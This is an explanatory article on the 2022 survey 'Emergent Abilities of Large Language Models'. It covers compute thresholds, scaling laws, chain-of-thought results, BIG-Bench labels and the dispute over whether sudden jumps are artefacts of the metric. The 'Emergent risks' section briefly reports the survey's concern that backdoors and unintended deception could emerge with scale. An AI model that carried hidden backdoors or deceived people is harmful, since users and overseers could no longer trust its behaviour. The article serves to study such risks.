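# "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) and its compute thresholds

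## What the paper means by an emergent ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) is a survey of how AI language models' skills change as the models get bigger. Jason Wei and Yi Tay, then researchers at Google, published it with fourteen co-authors in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. They gathered results that other teams had published for models built between 2020 and 2022, and trained no models of their own. They noticed that on some tests the smaller models did no better than guessing, and then a large model did much better. They called the skills behind such results emergent abilities. Most of their examples appear in models trained with somewhere between 10^22 and 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers have since replaced all of those models, but researchers still use the definition and still argue about it.

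### Compute, loss and test scores

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short piece of text, on average about 0.7 of a word in OpenAI's GPT-3. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters on a huge body of text so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. A set like this, with one developer and one design at several sizes, is a model family.

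The survey mostly measures size by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that went into training. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication. Outsiders can estimate the total without any access to the developer's machines:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The count ignores some work that grows with the length of the input, but this is a small share of the total in big models. For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion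 tokens = 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Brown and colleagues list 3.14 × 10^23 because the exact parameter count is a little under 175 billion.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still applies the rule to recent models, and its figures show why compute and parameter count are not interchangeable measures of model size. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^24 operations. That is more than five times GPT-3's total, in a model with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

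Training aims at a low cross-entropy loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. At one tenth it is 2.30. Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls along a remarkably smooth curve as models grow. When data is not the bottleneck, it follows

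L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5 percent. For compute, spent in the best proportions, the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute buys a loss about 11 percent lower. Fitted formulas of this sort are called scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a more general form, L(C) = L_∞ + A·C^(−α), with a floor L_∞ that the loss approaches but never crosses. It treats the formula as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another. Still, within a regime a developer can train a few cheap models, draw the line and read off the loss of an expensive one.

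People usually want a model to do tasks such as adding numbers or answering exam questions, not just to have a low loss, so researchers test it on such tasks. The survey's main examples use few-shot prompting, which Brown and colleagues made popular. The tester puts some solved examples into the model's input (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3), adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the text. The model's parameters don't change. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a film review labelled as positive or negative, followed by a new review for the model to label.

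The paper repeatedly uses two collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced set of more than 200 language tasks, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. A score on either means little without its chance level, the score that random guessing would get. Chance level is 25 percent on MMLU, which has four options per question, and close to zero on tasks where the model must write out the whole answer.

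### From physics to a working definition

The survey's general idea of emergence goes back to *More Is Different*, by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody can get by simple extrapolation from a few particles. His first example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that inverts, or turns inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody observes it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never inverts, so its left- or right-handedness can be treated as fixed. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but the description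 that fits them changes with size.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied the idea to AI in a January 2022 blog post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He used "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for those that are sharp. Emergence in his sense includes both sharp changes, such as the nuclear reaction that starts when enough uranium is packed together, and gradual ones, such as trades becoming specialised as a population grows.

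Wei, Tay and their co-authors narrowed this broad sense to language models. In their working definition, an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...". Steinhardt had made sharpness optional, but they look for a sharp change on a graph. The graph plots test scores against model scale, usually measured in training compute, on a logarithmic horizontal axis. For an emergent ability, scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance.

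Wei and Tay point out that multi-digit addition in the GPT-3 family follows this pattern: performance is flat from about 100 million to 13 billion parameters and then jumps. Brown and colleagues gave the models word-scrambling puzzles, and scores on most of them rose fairly smoothly with size, so those results do not fit the pattern. No model in the family could put the letters of reversed words back in order, so that ability is not emergent either, or at least not yet. The label applies to a particular test rather than to a skill in general, since the survey counts a different unscrambling task, from BIG-Bench, as emergent.

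Under the paper's definition, an emergent ability is absent below some scale, and its arrival cannot be extrapolated from smaller models. The paper's abstract presents the second claim as a consequence of the first. So does the differently worded abstract in Google's publication record, which describes abilities that have "close to random performance" in all but the larger models and "hence" cannot be predicted from a scaling law.

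An ability can be missing from every small model and still be predictable. If the small models all score 25 percent on a test, extrapolating those scores only predicts more scores of 25 percent, but some other measurement on the same models might be improving all along. The later dispute over metrics is about this possibility. Wei grants it in principle in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written the year after the survey, which calls it an open question whether smoother measures could forecast sudden jumps in other measures. Test scores can therefore show that small models lack an ability, but calling the ability unpredictable requires a separate argument that people tried the reasonable forecasting methods and they failed.

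### Techniques as abilities

The survey also applies the word to techniques for prompting a model or training it further. A technique is emergent if it gives no benefit, or does harm, below some scale and helps above it. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei's explanation is that small models cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning, so the steps they write make their answers worse.

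The paper compares performance on a task with random guessing, but it compares a technique with the same model working without that technique. Chain-of-thought prompting could therefore qualify as emergent even if a model's ordinary score on maths problems rose gradually with scale, so long as the prompting improved that score only at large scale. This makes the category a good deal looser than the phrase "not present in smaller models" suggests, since the smaller models lack the benefit of the technique rather than the skill itself.

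### Problems with the definition

The definition doesn't specify what sizes count as "smaller" and "larger". Wei acknowledges that, read literally, the first claim therefore holds for nearly everything language models can do, because a model with one or two parameters performs at random on most tasks. He credits the linguist Tal Linzen with the obvious fix, a stated lower limit on size, but doubts that many people are making "this quibble". The objection is more serious than a quibble, because without a lower limit the first claim excludes almost nothing and the whole definition rests on the second.

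The spacing of model sizes also affects how sudden an improvement looks. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any rise in that gap looks like a single leap. Critics have argued that testing enough sizes in between would show a gradual slope. As Wei restates the objection, surely a model with 1,000,000 parameters will not perform at chance while one with 1,000,001 scores 90 percent. Wei concedes this in theory, but answers that the curve would still be flat up to some point and then rise, and that the rise could not be predicted from the flat part. This is a fair reply, but it supports a bend in the curve rather than a jump.

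The paper also sets no numerical cutoff for "near chance" or "well above" it. To sort 210 BIG-Bench tasks, two authors went through the list together by hand and labelled as emergent only those they confidently agreed on. They admitted that any rule they chose would have been just as subjective, and they printed all the labels so that readers could check them.

Another objection comes from complexity science, the study of how many interacting parts produce large-scale order. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a sudden gain in test scores is neither required for emergence nor enough to show it. On their account, a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description of it becomes possible and still predicts what the system will do, which need not happen abruptly. For example, a physicist can track the position and momentum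 of every molecule in a fluid, or can predict the fluid's behavior from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, which leave out nearly all of that detail. They read Anderson in the same way, taking "different" to refer to the new variables. His slowly changing series of molecules fits that reading better than one that requires a sudden jump.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone speaks of emergence:

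- adding more generic parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description;
- the system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into an organisation that needs a new description;
- the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them;
- it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- what it gains on one task carries over to different tasks.

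Most of these concern the inside of the network, which a curve of test scores cannot show. A computer program that runs only once its last loop is written also improves suddenly when someone adds that loop, and they don't consider this emergent. They suspect that training may be similar. Water and quartz get their structure from simple parts following simple rules ("knowledge-out", in their terms), while organisms and language models get theirs from a rich environment ("knowledge-in"), so the training text may have more or less programmed in a new skill. They do not rule out emergence in language models. One candidate they discuss is a small model trained only on Othello moves, which formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale, though they see only weak evidence that it relied on this representation.

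Much of this objection is to the word "emergent". If the paper had used "sudden" throughout, its curves would be the same and developers would have the same trouble forecasting from them. The objection is stronger against the paper's comparison with phase transitions, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" combines parameters, training text and computation. A rise in test scores is also no evidence that anything inside the network reorganised.

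The philosopher Vladimír Havlík also wants to look inside the network, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that the abilities are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of its single neurons, each of which is simple. He finds the survey's definition "too phenomenological" because it describes how abilities look on a graph, ignores the mechanisms, and gives the false impression that only abilities with a sudden rise are emergent. If people had only ever built large models, he writes, nobody could compare them with small ones, so nobody could call any ability emergent in the survey's sense, even though the abilities and their causes would be the same.

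The thought experiment shows that the survey's term describes a comparison between models rather than a property of any one of them. But if whatever a network can do as a whole is emergent, as Havlík proposes, then the term no longer distinguishes sudden abilities from smooth ones, and a forecaster needs that distinction.

Wei et al. anticipated arguments over the word "emergence". They observe that people use it informally and can reasonably interpret it in many ways, and they say that they will use one focused sense. Havlík cites a list by Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni of three other senses in the recent literature, including a property that a model shows without explicit training for it and a property that it learned from its pre-training data. Because Wei et al. state their sense openly, they have a good answer to the charge that they misuse a term from physics. But they still set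 no lower limit on size and no cutoff for "near chance", so those have to be settled case by case, from the models and scores behind each curve.

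## The case for emergence and the thresholds the paper reported

Wei, Tay and their co-authors rest their case on the number and variety of their examples. Their main list has 22 entries with a compute figure, nine for tasks and thirteen for techniques. Nearly all come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each figure is an emergence threshold, meaning the training compute of the smallest tested model in a family that scores clearly above chance. For a technique, it is the compute of the smallest tested model that the technique helps. Eight of the entries, in order of compute:

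| Ability | Threshold (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for 8-digit addition (technique) | 8.9 × 10^19 | LaMDA, 40 million parameters |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| Instruction tuning (technique) | 1.3 × 10^23 | FLAN, 68 billion |
| Chain-of-thought on maths word problems (technique) | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| 4–5-digit addition and subtraction | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
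| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA | 5.0 × 10^23 | Gopher, 280 billion |
| Word in Context | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion |

Instruction tuning trains a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for new tasks. FLAN is a LaMDA model trained this way. The tuning lowered scores for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them at 68 billion. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its creators picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and no GPT-3 model beat chance on it. The small Gopher models didn't either, but the largest beat chance by more than 20 percent.

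Twenty of the 22 thresholds lie between 1.3 × 10^22 and 5.0 × 10^23. A threshold can only take the value of a model that somebody had trained, so this cluster mostly reflects the sizes of the large models of 2020 to 2022, rather than a range where language models gain new abilities. The 22 entries share just 11 different values. For 11 of the entries, the threshold belongs to the largest model that the survey lists for its family, so there is no larger model in that family to confirm the rise.

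On two-digit addition, the eight GPT-3 models that Brown and colleagues tested scored, from smallest to largest, 2, 4, 4, 5, 9, 12, 56 and 100 percent. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10 percent right and the 175-billion model got 80 percent. Memorisation does not explain the gain, because a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems. So the ability looks real, but the threshold of 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs belongs to a model that gets more than nine in ten three-digit sums wrong. Counting so low a score as emergence is defensible when chance is close to zero, and the survey applies an equally low bar to five-digit sums, where the largest model scored 9 to 10 percent. Getting most three-digit sums right took the next model up, which used 14 times the compute. In their blog post, Wei and Tay themselves put the 13-billion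 model on the flat part of the curve.

### Word in Context

The paper's best historical example is Word in Context, a test that GPT-3 failed and whose failure led experts to look for the cause in the model's design. The model must decide whether an ambiguous word means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing gets 50 percent, and the largest GPT-3 got 49.4 percent with 32 solved examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, but none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 was also weak at other comparisons between two sentences, such as deciding whether one implies the other.

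Brown and colleagues suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. GPT-3 processes text from left to right and learns by predicting the next token, so it processes the first sentence without access to the second. A bidirectional model can use the text on both sides of a word, and a denoising objective trains a model to restore deliberately corrupted text. They described a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size as a promising next step.

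Chinchilla, with 1.8 times GPT-3's compute, also failed to beat chance when given one solved example. Google then trained PaLM, which processes text from left to right as GPT-3 does. Scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, using about nine times the compute, raised its performance sharply to well above chance without a redesign. Both versions trained on the same number of tokens, so this comparison is cleaner than most in the survey.

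GPT-3 did, however, score about 55 percent with several examples on the development set, the questions that researchers use while building a system. Wei et al. discount this because the score didn't seem to come from scale and didn't hold up on the separate test set. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that another left-to-right model, with nearly as many parameters as PaLM, scored 51 percent with one example and 58 percent with several. Whether that model counts as having the ability depends on how many examples the prompt contains.

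PaLM's success shows that a score stuck at chance up to 5 × 10^23 operations was poor evidence that more scale wouldn't help. It doesn't show that the original diagnosis was wrong, because a different design might still have succeeded with less compute. BERT-Large, a far smaller bidirectional model, scored 69.6 percent, though the comparison is unfair to GPT-3 because only BERT-Large was trained on examples of the task.

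### Why writing out steps hurts small models and helps large ones

To test chain-of-thought prompting, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models eight solved problems with the working written out, then a new problem. They compared this with prompts that showed only the answers. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems:

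| Model | Parameters | Answer only (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

A model that answers directly has to produce the result right after reading the question. If it writes out steps first, it predicts each new step from the question and the steps before it, so it can work through the problem in pieces. But a wrong step also stays in the text, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

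Small models make a lot of those mistakes. Wei, Wang and colleagues describe the models' chains of thought as "fluent but illogical". Even when the worked examples showed the exact pattern, small models often failed to apply it to new names or symbols. They were also bad at the arithmetic within each step, and they often repeated themselves or strayed from the problem without reaching an answer the scorer could read. This last failure probably explains the smallest LaMDA's result on AQuA, an algebra test with five options per question. The model scored 23.5 percent when it answered directly and 8.3 percent with steps. Guessing would score 20 percent, so with steps it must often have failed to pick an option.

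To see what changed with scale, the same researchers read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed a substantial share of each kind. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger one converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

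The 137-billion-parameter LaMDA needed to write actual reasoning steps before its answer to benefit from them. To test whether any extra text would help, the researchers had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps. It scored 6.4 percent, about the same as with no steps. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1 percent.

The size at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help is much less clear than the survey's single figure suggests. The main text of the chain-of-thought paper puts it at around 100 billion parameters, yet the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score with the technique. According to the paper's appendix, the technique hurts most models below 10 billion. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a Stanford HAI explainer by Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani, puts the threshold at 10^22 operations, compared with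 1.3 × 10^23 in the survey. The threshold also depends on the task. The 8-billion PaLM improved from 55 to 75 percent at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible when it wrote out steps, while the 137-billion LaMDA still did worse with steps on AQuA.

Small models can learn to work in steps if they are trained to. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023), a review of the field, describes several teams that did this, though the models lost some of their general abilities and still lagged on problems that need a lot of knowledge. For the scratchpad entry in the *Emergent Abilities* list, researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate results of long additions, and this helped at roughly 1,500 times less compute than the chain-of-thought threshold. But small models couldn't pick up step-by-step working from eight examples in a prompt and apply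 it to varied word problems.

### Sorting BIG-Bench

A list of positive examples can't show how common emergence is. For that, the hand-sorting of 210 BIG-Bench tasks is better evidence, because it covers the failures too. By the lists in the survey's appendix, the two co-authors who did the sorting found:

- 67 emergent tasks, of which 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM;
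- 58 tasks on which scores improved smoothly;
- 45 flat tasks, on which no model beat chance;
- 40 others, including tasks with too few questions, scores unrelated to scale, or scores that got worse with scale.

About a third of the tasks were emergent, including unscrambling words and spotting irony. Performance improved smoothly on nearly as many, including unit conversion and general knowledge. It stayed flat on others, such as sudoku and finding checkmate in one move, and Wei et al. thought that such tasks might emerge next.

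Wei et al. looked for patterns in the keywords that task creators had assigned. The keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, which surprised the authors because some of the first examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks. Visual reasoning had the most flat tasks, 8 out of 13, as expected for models that only read text. Most keywords covered fewer than twenty tasks, so relabeling a few tasks could change the ranking. The authors concluded that there were no clear trends, and their lists would not have let anyone predict which tasks would be emergent.

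Some labels conflict with other parts of the paper. The appendix lists "periodic elements" as smooth, but the paper also plots it as one of three emergent tasks in a comparison of scoring methods. The appendix also lists BIG-Bench's version of TruthfulQA among the tasks that beat chance with no relation to scale, although TruthfulQA is a headline example in the main list. The headline result comes from Gopher, so the two labels don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the jump may not carry over to other model families. A task called "arithmetic" emerged at 1 billion parameters, too small a scale for the authors' categories, so they filed it under "other". Another emergent task, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about three percentage points. The count of 67 emergent tasks is therefore approximate, though errors of this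 size wouldn't change the overall picture. The authors also found that on six emergent tasks the models' loss kept improving while their scores stayed flat, which matters more for the later debate.

### How precise the thresholds are

The survey prints most thresholds to two significant figures, which makes them look like measurements of a critical point. They are really upper limits. If one model fails and the next size up succeeds, the crossing could be anywhere between the two. The compute figures in the survey's appendix make it possible to work out how wide each gap is:

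| Ability and family | Last model below (FLOP) | First model above (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition, GPT-3 | 1.20 × 10^22 | 2.31 × 10^22 | 1.9 |
| Word in Context, PaLM | 2.90 × 10^23 | 2.53 × 10^24 | 8.7 |
| MMLU, GPT-3 | 2.31 × 10^22 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 14 |
| Chain-of-thought on GSM8K, LaMDA | 6.78 × 10^21 | 1.20 × 10^23 | 18 |
| MMLU and TruthfulQA, Gopher | 1.28 × 10^22 | 5.46 × 10^23 | 43 |
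| MMLU, Chinchilla | 8.47 × 10^21 | 5.63 × 10^23 | 66 |

Some of these figures differ a little from the main list, which gives both Gopher and Chinchilla as 5.0 × 10^23, but the differences hardly matter next to gaps this wide. On MMLU, the ranges for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all include everything from 2.31 × 10^22 to 3.14 × 10^23, so the three families could have crossed at the same compute or more than ten times apart. The data don't show which, or how sudden the rise was. Only three-digit addition has a crossing known to within a factor of two, and there the model above the line still got most of its sums wrong.

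The appendix also understates the training compute of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model by a factor of ten. It lists 2.65 × 10^22 operations, less than half the figure for the same company's 12-billion-parameter model. The usual formula gives 6 × 52 billion parameters × 850 billion tokens, or 2.65 × 10^23. The main list has the correct value, so the error doesn't affect the threshold based on it. That threshold is for a technique in which a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true.

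None of this refutes Wei et al., who say that better data or training could lower a threshold and that they aren't claiming any specific scale is required. But it does mean that quoting 3.1 × 10^23 as the compute at which language models learn to pass exams is a mistake.

### Emergent risks

Near the end of the survey, Wei, Tay and their co-authors suggest that if models can gain useful abilities that nobody deliberately trained into them, they might gain harmful ones in the same way. They mention backdoors (hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger), unintended deception and harmful content. Some of these behaviours might exist only in future models, and others might already exist unnoticed. The responses they list include filtering training data, forecasting, governance and automated searches for harmful behaviour.

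The paper's evidence on how risks change with scale is mixed. Larger models did better on WinoGender, a test of gender bias about occupations. On BBQ, another bias test, bias could grow with scale when the context was ambiguous. Larger models could produce more toxic text, but prompts with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour reduced this. They memorised more of their training data, though removing duplicates from the data helped prevent this. On a test of truthfulness, larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods, but the largest Gopher did much better than chance on a multiple-choice version.

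None of these cases shows a harmful behaviour that was absent in small models and suddenly appeared in larger ones. The one clear jump, Gopher's on TruthfulQA, was an improvement. So in 2022 the argument rested on an analogy from useful abilities to harmful ones. Still, the argument doesn't depend on the jumps being sharp. A developer who finds that a model performs at chance on some dangerous task has learned little about a successor with 14 or 66 times the compute, unless someone also tests the sizes in between or finds a measurement that improves before the score does.

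## The view that the jumps come from how abilities are measured

Wei, Tay and their co-authors had warned in the survey that exact match, which gives credit only when the whole output equals the target, can make a series of small gains look like a sudden one. To check this, they took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models stayed near chance up to about 10^22 operations, and measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. On all six, the loss was already improving in the small models, but the authors could not use this to predict at what scale the scores would rise.

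Three of the six tasks ask for a written answer: modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet. On these, a falling loss means that the model assigns more probability to the right answer. The other three are multiple choice, and on those the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones. The survey attributes this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. A model that puts 99 percent on one of two options at random has an average loss of 2.31 on both the right option and the wrong one. If it puts 50 percent on each, both losses drop to 0.69, but its accuracy stays at chance. The losses on right and wrong options diverged only at a larger scale, where accuracy also rose. So on the multiple-choice tasks, much of the early improvement in loss may have come from reduced overconfidence.

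The co-authors also rescored three written-answer tasks with every metric BIG-Bench offered, including several that give partial credit. All the scores still jumped at the same scale, so they concluded that harsh scoring did not fully explain the jumps. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of these metrics count shared words. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, so an answer with one wrong digit scores no better than a wild guess. The same is probably true of naming a chemical element. The third task, phonetic transliteration, has longer answers that could earn partial credit.

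### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned these doubts into a general explanation, and won an outstanding paper award at that year's NeurIPS conference. They start from scaling laws and suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as it grows. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token, so p rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the scorer demands all of them. If the model gets each token right independently of the others, then

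accuracy ≈ p^L

A gentler score is the token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For a five-token answer, the two scores behave like this:

| p | Loss per token | Accuracy, p^5 (%) | Edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
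| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59.0 | 0.5 |

Each step in p removes exactly one wrong token. But the first step adds only 3 points of accuracy and the last adds 42.

A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. At p = 0.3, the model answers about one question in 400 correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it will get every question wrong 78 percent of the time, and a researcher who saw that score would conclude that the ability is absent. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same model would get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few large models, so the steep part of the curve often has only one or two points on it.

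Multiple-choice tests can also create sudden jumps, because the model gets full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. A tiny shift in probability can therefore turn a 0 into a 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a reported ability can appear to jump suddenly when a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale but the benchmark reports only how often that score exceeds a cutoff.

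The derivation rests on two assumptions. The first is independence, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. The second, more important assumption is that p rises smoothly on the task in question. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a large body of text, and Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that the loss on a particular answer is a different quantity. The average can fall smoothly even if the loss on four-digit sums does not.

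### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement looked gradual.

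Next they kept accuracy as the score and generated more test questions. All the models, even the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with each extra digit, as p^L predicts. This is their most damaging result for the survey's definition, because it shows that the small models had some ability on these two tasks but answered correctly too rarely for the earlier tests, with fewer questions, to detect it.

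Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, are not persuaded by this explanation. They note that the edit-distance curves have irregularities, and that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one token away but wrong by 7,000. They also object that the plots of the larger test use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gradual. They're right that the rise is still there, but p^L predicts a steep rise, so this isn't evidence against the explanation. A bigger problem is that the family has only four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the top two, and a curve with so few points can't rule out a kink.

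For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. Using Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that over 92 percent of the cases came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics had any labelled case. This fits their theory, but the 92 percent figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks, including those where performance improves smoothly, that use the same two metrics. If most tasks use them, most emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause.

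They also calculated an "emergence score" for every combination of task, metric and model family, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. At most five metrics showed possible emergence. Berti and colleagues say the cutoff was 100, which they find too strict, and suggest that scores from 20 might also count. But their own example of an obvious jump, four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, gets only 8.5, which is below even the looser cutoff. With so few models per family, the score is not much use for finding jumps.

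LaMDA's outputs were public, so the researchers could rescore them. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to show emergence under the multiple-choice grade metric, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar curves by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce such a curve from smooth progress, but not that this happened with any particular language task.

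Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with around 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, some combination will probably look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000, which is still a large number. Their conclusion is milder than their title, because they say only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and state explicitly that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities.

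### Wei's replies

In a May 2023 blog post, Wei answered the measurement argument by starting from what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei sees no use in partial credit here, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. The 2724 example supports him. But he is defending exact match as a measure of usefulness, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues were disputing whether the jump reveals a sudden change in the model. Even if a user cares only about exact answers, the probability behind them can rise steadily.

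His next reply is stronger. He says a smooth substitute matters a great deal if it lets someone predict the score that people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any substitute could. Redrawing a curve after the large model exists is much easier than forecasting it. Even if the theory is right, forecasting is hard because small errors in p become large errors in p^L. If a developer extrapolates from small models and expects p = 0.8, give or take 0.05, the predicted accuracy for a 5-token answer is between 24 and 44 percent. For a 20-token answer, the range is 0.3 to 3.9 percent, a factor of twelve.

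Wei also points out that some losses are not smooth. On phonetic transliteration, LaMDA's loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. This directly challenges the theory, which depends on a smooth loss. The jump in BLEU on the same task is much weaker evidence against it. Although BLEU gives partial credit for shared runs of words, simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show it dropping sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5 to 10 percent. The kink in the loss, however, comes from one task and one model family. According to the survey's list of models, LaMDA's two largest models also trained on roughly two and five times as many tokens as the 29-billion-parameter model below them, so the amount of training data is a possible confounder.

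Later work has made this reply more convincing. Du and colleagues found that MMLU performance still jumps on continuous metrics. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that in the open Pythia models, the probability of the correct token, the p that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed to be smooth, rises sharply both during training and across model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the jumps. Models of the same size can split into successes and failures depending only on the random seed used in training. The share of successes changes gradually with scale, but a developer who trains one model per size may see a leap. The split remained when they used continuous measures of loss.

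Wei also cites tasks on which models get worse for several sizes and then suddenly improve. He doubts that any change of metric would make those curves smooth or predictable. The formula supports this, because p^L rises whenever p rises. Exact match can therefore exaggerate progress but cannot turn it into a decline, so something in the models' behaviour must have changed direction. However, these curves differ in shape from the survey's, which stay flat and then rise, so they support unpredictability in general more than they support the survey's particular examples.

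### Why a better Brier score need not mean knowledge

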